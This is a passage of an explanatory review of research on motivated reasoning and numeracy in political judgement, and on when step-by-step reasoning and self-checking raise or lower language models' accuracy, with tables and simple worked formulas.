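| Gun control, first experiment | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Affirmative action, second experiment | 0.26 | 0.51 |
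| Gun control, second experiment | 0.10 | 0.48 |

Each figure comes from only 17 to 24 students. The more knowledgeable students were more biased in three of the four comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear only for affirmative action. Rating a balanced set of arguments also made some attitudes more extreme. On affirmative action, the most knowledgeable students' attitudes became about 27% more extreme, but the least knowledgeable students' attitudes also became about 20% more extreme.

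Political knowledge also differs from reasoning skill. Students who know how Congress overrides a veto have probably followed politics for years, perhaps because they already cared about their side. Taber and Lodge accept that someone who has thought hard about an issue may reasonably trust her own conclusion over her opponents' new arguments, but they don't think this excuses avoiding the other side altogether.

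### A skin cream and a gun ban

Numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, is closer to what a course in reasoning teaches. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested whether it helps people to read political data fairly. In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question numeracy test and one problem about the results of an invented study. Some people saw these results for a new skin cream:

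| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. The right method is to compare the share who got better in each group:

With the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 75%

Without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) = 84%

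So the people who used the cream did worse. But the cream seems to work if you take either of two tempting shortcuts. More of its users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more people got better with it than without it (223 against 107). Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would mislead people.

On this problem, a little skill can be worse than none. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, point out that someone who ignored the numbers and guessed would be right half the time, while someone who used the shortcut of comparing 223 with 107 would always be wrong.

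In two of the four versions of the problem, the curve that Kahan and colleagues fitted to their results dips in the middle, with its lowest point at three or four right answers on the numeracy test. The dip may come from the type of curve they used, which rises equally on both sides of its lowest point. The sharp improvement among the most numerate people could have also raised the curve at the least numerate end, where there were few people to influence the fit.

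Other participants saw the same four numbers labeled as results from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns now showed how many cities had a fall in crime and how many had a rise. For both topics, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the right answer. Each version of the gun table therefore supported an answer that one political side would welcome and the other would not.

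Across all versions, 59% of people gave the wrong answer. Among people who got at least seven answers right on the numeracy test, 75% solved the skin-cream problem, and politics made no clear difference. Only 57% of equally numerate people solved the gun problem.

Kahan and colleagues then estimated that, among people with three right answers on the numeracy test, those who saw a welcome gun table were 25 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than those who saw an unwelcome one. Among people with seven right answers, the gap was 45 points. Researchers call this larger gap motivated numeracy. The 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could have been small.

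The gap widened because numeracy helped people mainly with tables whose correct reading suited their politics. On these tables, highly numerate conservatives did 21 points better than less numerate ones, and highly numerate liberals did 32 points better than less numerate ones. On unwelcome tables the advantages were 3 and 11 points, which could have been due to chance. Highly numerate people were therefore no worse than others at reading unwelcome data. They were more accurate overall, but their accuracy depended more on whether the result suited their politics.

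Kahan and colleagues explain this as identity-protective cognition. One citizen's opinion about a gun ban has almost no effect on crime, but if it offends her friends and colleagues, she can lose their trust. If a quick look at the table seems to support her side's answer, she stops there. If it seems to support the opposite answer, she looks harder, and she is more likely to find the right answer if she is numerate. On this account, better teaching of mathematics and science would do little to settle political disputes about facts.

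### Attempts to repeat the result

An early replication attempt failed, but it was too small to be strong evidence. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that students read political data in a biased way, but did not find that more numerate students were more biased. In emails that appear in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that the sample was small and varied little in politics or numeracy. Sloman replied that he and Ballarini had made up for the small sample by giving each student more problems.

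Kahan was right about this. Brandt (2017) explains in *Key Insight* that Ballarini and Sloman started with 66 students, 1% of whom were conservative. Giving each student more problems helps researchers compare problems, but it doesn't make up for the lack of conservatives or people with poor numeracy. In *Rumors of the "Non-Replication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are Greatly Exaggerated*, Kahan and Peters (2017) also reported their own successful replication.

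Later studies were much larger. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) tested 3,000 people, using an analysis fixed in advance. According to Yu and Opfer, the study found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap.

Kahan could still object that a large sample may not resemble the American public. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to answer this objection. They used a panel whose organisers select members at random from the whole country, and one of the original experimenters agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. They had 2,355 participants, more than twice as many as the original experiment. Each participant saw the original numbers, presented as results for one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration,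 police accountability or taxation.

People were biased, since they were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the table suited their politics. But more numerate people were no more biased than others. The same increase in numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points when the table suited people's politics and by 11.0 points when it went against them, with a margin of error of about four points on the difference.

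On gun control, the original study's topic, the pattern was if anything reversed. The political gap was 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half. Only taxation gave a result like the original. Both topics could differ from the overall result by chance, since each had fewer than 500 people. The overall result is more reliable and is the best evidence available on whether numeracy increases political bias in this task.

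Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier attempts by other researchers to find the effect. One, in Australia, found it, six did not, and three, including the study by Persson and colleagues, had mixed results. This count makes the failures look more independent than they are, because Daniel Västfjäll and Gustav Tinghög both co-authored four of the ten papers.

One of those four found no political bias that numeracy could increase. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) showed 1,114 Americans similar tables on subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Democrats and Republicans read the tables about equally well, even though they disagreed sharply about the pandemic.

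Most of these experiments showed some people welcome data and others unwelcome data, so they could not measure how biased any one person was. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, measured this by showing each participant two invented studies. Stricter regulations reduced carbon dioxide emissions in one study and increased emissions in the other. Someone who wants stricter regulations and thinks both studies support them is misreading the data in her own favour.

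Researchers tested 556 people in Britain and then another 1,198. People's attitudes to regulation influenced how they interpreted the two studies they read, but no more among numerate people than among others. Numerate people were better at noticing that the studies had opposite results.

### Loyalty or prior belief?

Even if numerate people did read political data more one-sidedly, the reason might be their existing beliefs about the facts rather than group loyalty. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand suggested in 2021 that people who reason well may rely more on such beliefs. Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether gun bans work, so they could read the same data differently without trying to protect their standing in a group.

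Relying on prior beliefs is often sensible. Suppose earlier research has made a woman 90% sure that gun bans reduce crime. She then reads one study that found the opposite, a result three times as likely if bans increase crime as if they reduce it. Her odds should fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so she should still be 75% sure that bans reduce crime. If someone asks her what this study found, the right answer is that crime rose. But if she takes the question to be about gun bans in general, she will say that they reduce crime, and the researchers will mark her wrong.

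Prior beliefs also affect how carefully people check. An accountant who calculates that a corner shop made a profit of a million pounds will reasonably go over her figures again. Someone who expects gun bans to work might also look again at the table if a quick look suggests that they don't, and numerate people will more often find the mistake in their first reading. This would produce the same results as Kahan's explanation, but without assuming that people are afraid of losing friends.

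One result in the original experiment hints that expectations matter. People of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to solve the gun problem when the data showed that the ban increased crime than when the data showed that it reduced crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that many people of different political outlooks expected a ban to be ineffective.

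Stagnaro and colleagues tested the objection by asking what people believed about the topic. After accounting for these beliefs, they found that people were 8.1 points more likely to be right if the table suited their politics, and a further 6.1 points more likely if it fitted their beliefs. Neither advantage clearly increased with numeracy. People seem to be influenced by both their politics and their prior beliefs. The 8.1 points may still include some effect of belief, since a survey is unlikely to capture everything someone thinks about a policy.

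Yu and Opfer got different results depending on how they measured people's leanings. They gave 1,000 Americans recruited online either the gun problem or the skin-cream problem. They found no clear sign of motivated numeracy when they classified people by party and ideology. But when they used people's earlier answers about whether gun control reduces crime, more numerate people interpreted the data in a more one-sided way. The two measures were only weakly correlated in this sample (r = 0.24), so they often put people on different sides.

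The same thing happened with the skin cream, which has nothing to do with party loyalty. Many people still had expectations about it, and 57% leaned towards thinking that it would make a rash worse. This fits the idea that numerate people rely on prior beliefs, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Yu and Opfer had planned only the comparison by political outlook. They added the comparison by prior belief after the planned one failed to show the effect.

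Their skin cream results are also odd. People were right 37% of the time when the data agreed with their expectations and 61% of the time when it disagreed, but bias towards one's own beliefs should produce the opposite. The study by Stagnaro and colleagues is better evidence because it was larger and more representative, and it did not find that numerate people rely more on prior beliefs.

Yu and Opfer helped people read the data by drawing each group's results as a shaded line, which shows the proportions directly. Accuracy rose from 43% to 56%. The lines helped about as much with the gun ban as with the skin cream, so at least some mistakes about political data come from the difficulty of the arithmetic.

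The philosophical paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) argues that Kahan's explanation contains "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". In that explanation, loyalty affects whether a person bothers to do the arithmetic. A numerate person who does it reaches the answer the data support, while one who doesn't makes the mistake most people make about the skin cream. The paper concludes that the explanation therefore gives little support to the idea that people bend facts to protect their identity.

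This is partly a dispute about words. If people stop checking once they reach the answer they want, their conclusions will lean towards that answer even though each step is honest. But the distinction matters when designing a course, because people who stop too early could learn to always compare the proportions, whereas people who twist whatever they find would need a reason to want the truth.

### Analytic thinkers and the news

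The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled* describes a meta-analysis by Mubashir Sultan and colleagues. They combined the original data from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true.

People who scored higher on analytic thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones and more inclined to call headlines false. But they also showed more partisan bias, meaning that their judgments depended more on whether a headline suited their politics.

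| Share of headlines she believes | Less analytic reader | More analytic reader |
|---|---|---|
| True and welcome | 65% | 75% |
| False and welcome | 45% | 35% |
| True and unwelcome | 60% | 55% |
| False and unwelcome | 40% | 15% |

If there are equal numbers of each kind of headline, the less analytic reader judges about 60% of them correctly and the more analytic reader about 70%. Both believe 55% of the welcome headlines, but the less analytic reader believes 50% of the unwelcome ones and the more analytic reader only 35%. The more analytic reader is better at judging both welcome and unwelcome headlines, but is also a little more likely to reject a true one because she dislikes it.

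This is the best evidence that skilled thinkers are more partisan, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the experiments with tables. Analytic people may know more about politics, and some of the stories they reject may conflict with things they have good reason to believe. More years of education made no clear difference to how well people told true headlines from false ones, so analytic thinkers' advantage does not seem to come simply from more schooling.

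The kind of news may also matter. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation* separates news about policy from softer news, such as sensational or human-interest stories, and looks at cognitive reflection, the tendency to question one's first answer. Psychologists often measure this tendency with trick questions. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5.

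The paper combines data from earlier studies with new experiments in the United States and Greece. More reflective people showed more political bias about policy news but not about soft news. In the earlier data they were also better at telling true news from false news of both kinds, but this did not hold consistently in the new experiments. Perhaps policy news gives a skilled reasoner more to argue with. She can question a claim about the effects of a tax in more ways than a report that a senator has been arrested.

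In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in Britain. Their 504 participants gave 4,963 ratings of news messages and favoured messages that suited their views. The links between this bias and cognitive reflection were probably small. On political topics, reflective people were more likely to be slightly less biased than slightly more. Results for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, were inconclusive.

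The American meta-analysis had over 20 times as many participants, so it is better evidence about how Americans judge headlines, but the British study is a reason not to assume that people elsewhere do the same. Tappin also co-wrote the 2023 replication and the 2021 paper on prior beliefs, so these three challenges to the claim are not fully independent either.

### Would lessons make people more partisan?

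None of these studies can show whether training in reasoning makes people more biased about politics, because they compared people who already differed in knowledge, numeracy or analytic thinking, and probably in schooling and political interest too. A course would change a student's skill but leave her party, friends and interest in politics much the same. It could also teach habits that numerate people don't necessarily have, such as checking welcome results as carefully as unwelcome ones. Bishop's critical thinking students practised something like this on capital punishment, but nobody measured whether they became less partisan.

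Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, improved people's numeracy with practice in approximate arithmetic, and their judgements of risk became more consistent. A study of partisan bias could combine this training with the skin-cream experiment by randomly assigning people to different amounts of training, then giving each person one table with a politically welcome result and one with an unwelcome result. If the gap in accuracy between the tables were wider after a few lessons than after none, and narrower again after many, that would be good evidence of a valley.

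## When does step-by-step reasoning lower a model's accuracy?

Step-by-step reasoning lowers a language model's accuracy when the model is too weak to get the steps right, and it can make even strong models get simple questions wrong. It usually makes models much more accurate at mathematics, and it makes little difference to most other tasks. Most of the experiments compare the same model with and without written reasoning, so they test the effect of using reasoning and can't show the effect of learning only part of it.

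### Small models and large ones

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to reason by showing them examples. Before most arithmetic questions, they put eight example questions, each followed by a few sentences of working and an answer. For comparison, they also used the same examples without the working. They tested models with different numbers of parameters, the internal values adjusted during training. The table shows the percentage of one set of school-level word problems that models from Google (LaMDA and PaLM) and OpenAI (GPT-3) answered correctly.

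| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The small models already scored low on these problems, so their accuracy could not fall far, but step-by-step reasoning lowered it more on easier ones. On single-step problems, the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell from 13.5% to 3.9%. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water, the accuracy of the smallest LaMDA fell from 46% to 25%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

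Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. This resembles half-learned reasoning, since the models could imitate the style of a worked solution without getting the steps right. But a small model is not an early stage of a large one, so accuracy losses in small models and gains in large ones don't show that any model got worse and then recovered.

The gains in large models came from the content of the steps. When the largest LaMDA model wrote a row of dots before its answer instead of reasoning, it scored 6.4%, about the same as when it answered directly. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either.

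Large models sometimes lost accuracy too. The largest GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on a set of commonsense questions. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) later compared 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found large gains from step-by-step reasoning mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Because a small average effect can hide large losses on particular tasks, other researchers looked for tasks where reasoning lowered accuracy substantially.

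### Tasks where thinking in words harms people

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gave language models versions of six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they think in words.

In one task, hidden rules generate strings of letters. The model sees 15 of these strings and must judge whether a new string follows the same rules. Half of the test strings do. People can learn to recognize such strings without being able to explain how, and some studies, though not all, have found that they do worse when they try to put the rules into words. Most of the models also did worse when they reasoned step by step.

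| Model | Correct when answering directly | Correct with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

The largest gap, 36 points, was between two different models. On a sample of 440 problems, GPT-4o got 94.0% right when it answered directly, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model from the same company, got 57.7%. Liu and colleagues could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so other differences between the models may explain part of the gap. The 23-point drop when GPT-4o reasoned step by step is better evidence, because both scores come from the same model.

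In another task, models saw a picture of a person and had to find that person among five other pictures. All five faces fitted the same description of age, hair and eye colour, so describing them in words did little to tell them apart. All six models scored lower with a chain of thought. GPT-4o fell from 64% to 51%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by far the best at the task, fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%. The two weakest models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, with or without reasoning, so their drops are weak evidence that reasoning hurts.

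In a third task, models sorted ten vehicles into two groups and learned from feedback over up to 15 rounds. One feature of the vehicles predicted the right group in eight cases out of ten. Only the licence plate was unique to each vehicle, so a model that remembered the plates could get all ten right. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight correct out of ten, apparently because it kept applying the general rule based on that one feature.

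When Liu and colleagues explicitly told the models to match licence plates, reasoning no longer slowed them down. The models could already carry out the right method, but they did not use it unprompted. Like the scientists who applied a rule about p-values when asked which patients had lived longer, the models applied a generally useful rule instead of giving the simple answer.

On the other three tasks, the models did not follow the human pattern. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% to 94% on one set of such statements, although Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 73% to 68%. People also make worse choices among four apartments if they deliberate after briefly seeing a long list of facts. The models could look back at every fact, and reasoning mostly helped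 them. People do better on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words, but a chain of thought made no clear difference to the models.

Liu and colleagues compared all 50 of their results with 378 results from *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, and none had as large an average loss in accuracy as theirs. Psychology therefore seems a good guide to where reasoning might fail. However, the 50 results came from only six tasks, which makes the comparison less decisive, and it doesn't show how often people ordinarily give models tasks like these.

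### Many small steps or a few big ones?

Reasoning can also fail on tasks that suit it, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step is right with probability 1 − *e*, and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance that all *n* steps are right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If a model makes a mistake in 2% of its steps, a chain of 10 steps is free of mistakes 82% of the time, and a chain of 50 steps only 36% of the time. The model could take fewer, larger steps, but each one would be harder.

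Suppose a problem takes 24 operations, such as additions, and a model can spread them over many steps or pack them into a few. Each step has a 1% risk of a mistake, such as miscopying a number. Packing *k* operations into a step adds a risk of 0.2% × *k*² for a weak model and 0.02% × *k*² for a strong one.

| Steps | Operations in each | Weak model gets the answer | Strong model gets the answer |
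|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 49% | 92% |
| 4 | 6 | 71% | 93% |
| 12 | 2 | 80% | 88% |
| 24 | 1 | 75% | 78% |

The weak model does best with about 12 steps and the strong one with three or four. If both wrote 24 steps, the strong model would lose more accuracy, because it hardly benefits from splitting up work it can already do.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, proved that accuracy rises and then falls in this way under a simple model of reasoning. For a problem with *T* operations, which a language model solves in *N* steps, their formula for accuracy is

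*α* [(1 − *T*/*C*)(1 − *T*/(*NM*))]ᴺ.

The first factor inside the square brackets is the chance of setting up the next step correctly, where *C* is the difficulty of the hardest problems that the model's training covers. The second is the chance of answering that step correctly, where *M* measures how many operations the model can handle at once, and *α* is a constant. The best number of steps is therefore larger for harder problems and smaller for more capable models.

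Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They had each model attempt 30 difficult competition problems 60 times, with solutions of varying length. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was most accurate with 14 steps, and one with 72 billion was most accurate with 4. The larger model's longest solutions were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than its solutions of the best length. Luck probably exaggerated this gap, because Wu and colleagues used the same solutions to choose the best length and to measure its accuracy.

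Other studies have found that both too little and too much reasoning can lower accuracy. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that most problems have a minimum length of reasoning below which a model fails, whether it reasons in bullet points, bare numbers or Chinese. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length across a range of models and ten tasks. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts that more capable models need shorter reasoning. In its tests on competition mathematics, the hardest problems had no clear best length, but too much reasoning could still lower accuracy.

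*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models reasoned for longer on questions they got wrong, but probably because those questions were harder. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing several attempts at the same question. On mathematics tests, the attempt with the shortest reasoning was 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate, on average, than one chosen at random, and the attempt with the longest was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate.

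Even this comparison doesn't prove that the extra length caused the mistakes. A model that makes an early mistake may write more because it runs into contradictions and tries other approaches. The mistake would then have caused the long reasoning, and cutting the reasoning short might not have produced the right answer.

### Does each step get riskier?

In the simplest version of Wu and colleagues' theory, the tenth step of a solution is as likely to go wrong as the first if both are equally difficult. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposed that later steps are more likely to go wrong. A model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text as it writes each new piece. Guo and colleagues suggest that as the reasoning gets longer, attention spreads more thinly and the model is more likely to lose track of where it is in the problem.

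They tested this with puzzles in which a model has to rearrange a row of items by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles whose shortest solution took 10 swaps, 34% of those that took 30, and fewer than 10% of those that took more than 50. If every swap were equally risky, a success rate of 78% for 10 swaps would imply 47% for 30 and 29% for 50. Guo and colleagues instead estimated the risk at step *d* as

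0.02 + 0.001*d*.

This gives success rates of about 77%, 34% and 10%. The researchers chose the two numbers to fit these results, so the match is not independent support for the theory. But they also showed that a constant risk fitted significantly worse.

However, the model has to find the solution as well as carry it out, and choosing the right swap may be harder at every point in a puzzle that needs 30 swaps than in one that needs 10. The experiment therefore doesn't show that more reasoning about the same puzzle lowers accuracy. When Guo and colleagues encouraged the models to reason for longer, accuracy rose by about one point.

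Guo and colleagues also trained one 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length. Its accuracy on the harder puzzles rose by only 0.9 points, which they took as a sign that the model's design was the limit. They had expected a gain of 5 points if the main problem were the length or difficulty of the steps, but Wu and colleagues made no such prediction. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with addition, a small model trained on solutions of the best length outperformed a larger one trained on solutions of mixed length. The two studies used different tasks, so neither result refutes the other.

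The direct evidence about attention is also limited. Guo and colleagues found that attention spread out as the reasoning got longer, but they calculated that this accounts for only about 11% of the growth in risk. They attribute the rest to weakening attention to the important parts of the text, but they did not measure that effect separately.

Some of the best evidence for a growing risk comes from Wu and colleagues' experiment with a small model that adds up a row of numbers. Each problem had 24 additions. The last column shows the error rate per step that would produce the observed accuracy if every step were equally likely to go wrong.

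| Steps | Final answers correct | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 94% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 89% | 1.0% |
| 24 | 68% | 1.6% |

The 24-step solution has the easiest steps, each with one addition, yet its implied error rate is the highest. Each step seems to be riskier in a long solution. Attention is one possible cause, but this small model may also have learned some kinds of step better than others. Guo and colleagues think that step difficulty and the added risk in longer solutions probably both matter.

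### Long reasoning about simple questions

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed questions to make models less accurate the more they reasoned, and tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In some questions, they stated that you have an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, then asked how many fruits you have, to which the answer was always two.

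Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's largest model, got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% with long reasoning. Claude's accuracy fell to about 80% when the irrelevant material was computer code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five irrelevant statements about probability. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and asking it to reason for longer made it more accurate on the questions with code.

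Gema and colleagues varied the length of the models' reasoning in two ways. In some tests they told the model how much reasoning to do. In others they set no length, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both kinds of test, so longer reasoning probably caused some of its mistakes. The steep fall in DeepSeek R1's accuracy appeared only in the second kind, so its long reasoning could have been a result of its difficulty with the questions, not the cause of its mistakes.

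While reasoning, models sometimes considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details. They also mistook easy questions for famous hard ones. One question gave a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of *n* share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. The answer was one, but models tried to solve the well-known birthday problem instead. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate on such questions, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognize.

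Reasoning can also replace a sensible first guess with a less sensible theory. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Showing it a few example students with their real grades largely prevented this, much as further cases exposed the beginners' poor theories in Sanchez and Dunning's study.

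Gema and colleagues wrote or selected these questions to show what can go wrong, but they found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned.

### Do newer models still lose accuracy?

Studies from 2026 have found accuracy losses in several other areas, though some have simpler explanations than too much reasoning. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The hardest questions are about chains of beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks the ball is. On a test with many such questions, o3 scored 84% at its lowest level of reasoning effort and 69% at its highest. On two easier tests, the level of effort hardly affected scores.

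Reasoning had mixed effects on the models that Gong and colleagues could run with and without it. On the hardest test, reasoning lowered the score of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters from 56% to 48%, but raised the score of one with 32 billion from 59% to 68%. When Gong and colleagues stopped the smaller model's reasoning after at most 1,500 tokens (short pieces of text) and made it answer, its score rose to 71%.

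The cause may have been a limit on the length of answers. Where they could, Gong and colleagues set a maximum of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. Most of DeepSeek R1's wrong answers on the hardest test were about that long, so many may have been wrong because they were cut off before the model reached a conclusion, not because it reasoned badly. If the limit also applied to o3, it could explain some of that model's fall. Researchers would need to repeat the test with a much higher limit to rule this out.

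Step-by-step reasoning may not help models check the letters in a word, because they usually process English in pieces of several letters. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight models with up to 32 billion parameters whether strings of letters read the same backwards. Given four examples, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. Those were the only two models whose reasoning Larni and colleagues could actually switch on and off.

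For another small model, Qwen3-8B, the effect of reasoning depended on the questions. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, found that reasoning doubled its score on competition mathematics, from 18.3% to 36.7%. On a set of extremely difficult expert questions, its score fell from 3.0% to 1.5%, but it got so few right either way that the drop could easily be chance.

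*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the most capable models in these comparisons, on 100 puzzles that most adults should find easy. For example, should you walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street? You have to drive, because the agency needs the car, but models often recommend walking because the agency is so close.

| | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
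|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both did slightly better overall with extended reasoning, but worse on some kinds of puzzles. GPT-5.4's score fell by 26.7 points on puzzles that invite a naive mistake about physics, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 20 points on puzzles that depend on the exact scope of a phrase. Tang suggests that the models' first answers were sometimes right and that further reasoning led them to wrong ones.

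The evidence for this is weak. Tang tested two models on 20 kinds of puzzle, with only five puzzles of each kind. Tang reports 300 answers from each model, or about three per puzzle, but elsewhere gives the number as ten per puzzle. With three answers per puzzle, a fall of 26.7 points is a difference of four answers out of 15. Across 20 kinds of puzzle and two models, a few falls this large could occur by chance even if reasoning did no harm. Tang also compared separate runs with and without extended reasoning, which can't show that a model first had the right answer and then abandoned it.

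Both companies have since released stronger models, so these results don't show whether the best current models still lose accuracy on some kinds of question. But they suggest that step-by-step reasoning was already raising accuracy slightly overall and lowering it only in exceptional cases.

Training may also change whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound. Before its developers trained it to reason, its accuracy collapsed as its reasoning got longer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, its results were erratic and longer reasoning had no clear benefit. When the developers also rewarded good reasoning and penalized needless length, its accuracy rose to a peak of 77.1% with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. This comparison is more relevant to half-learned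 reasoning because it varies the model's training as well as the length of its reasoning.

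## Does a model that checks its own answers get more of them right?

A model that checks its own answers gets more of them right only if it fixes more mistakes than it introduces. Many older models introduced more than they fixed. Results for newer models are mixed, but the gains are large and reliable on problems whose answers are easy to check.

### When checking does harm

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly at first. When it reviews its answers, it spoils a share *h* of the right ones and repairs a share *f* of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is then

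*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Checking lowers accuracy whenever *ah* is greater than (1 − *a*)*f*. This happens when *a* is above the break-even point,

*f* / (*f* + *h*).

If *h* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.3, the break-even point is 75%. A model that starts with 50 right answers out of 100 loses 5 and gains 15, so it ends with 60. A model that starts with 80 loses 8 and gains 6, so it ends with 78. Both models are equally good at checking, but checking hurts the stronger one because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to lose.

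If a model's first answers improve from 50% to 80% correct, its accuracy after checking still rises, from 60% to 78%, so there is no valley, although the model would now do better without checking. A valley could appear while a model learns to check. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and never changes its answers. It then learns to doubt them, spoiling and repairing answers at the rates above, and its accuracy falls to 78%. With more training, it spoils only 2% of its right answers and repairs 40% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rises to 86%.

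If the two rates stay constant, repeated checking moves accuracy towards the break-even point, whether it starts above or below it. The model that started at 80% would fall to 78%, then 76.8%, then about 76%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) predicts this kind of convergence. In its test on school-level maths problems, asking a small Llama model "Are you sure?" made its accuracy fall towards a lower limit.

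*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured both rates for 29 models that anyone can download. Three results show how much starting accuracy matters.

| Model and task | Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Right after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 88.2% |
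| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading questions | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 87.6% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their mistakes, but the larger one was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. It still lost accuracy because it started above about 86%, the accuracy at which corrections and new mistakes would cancel out. Olmo corrected fewer mistakes but gained accuracy because it kept nearly all its right answers. Checking lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

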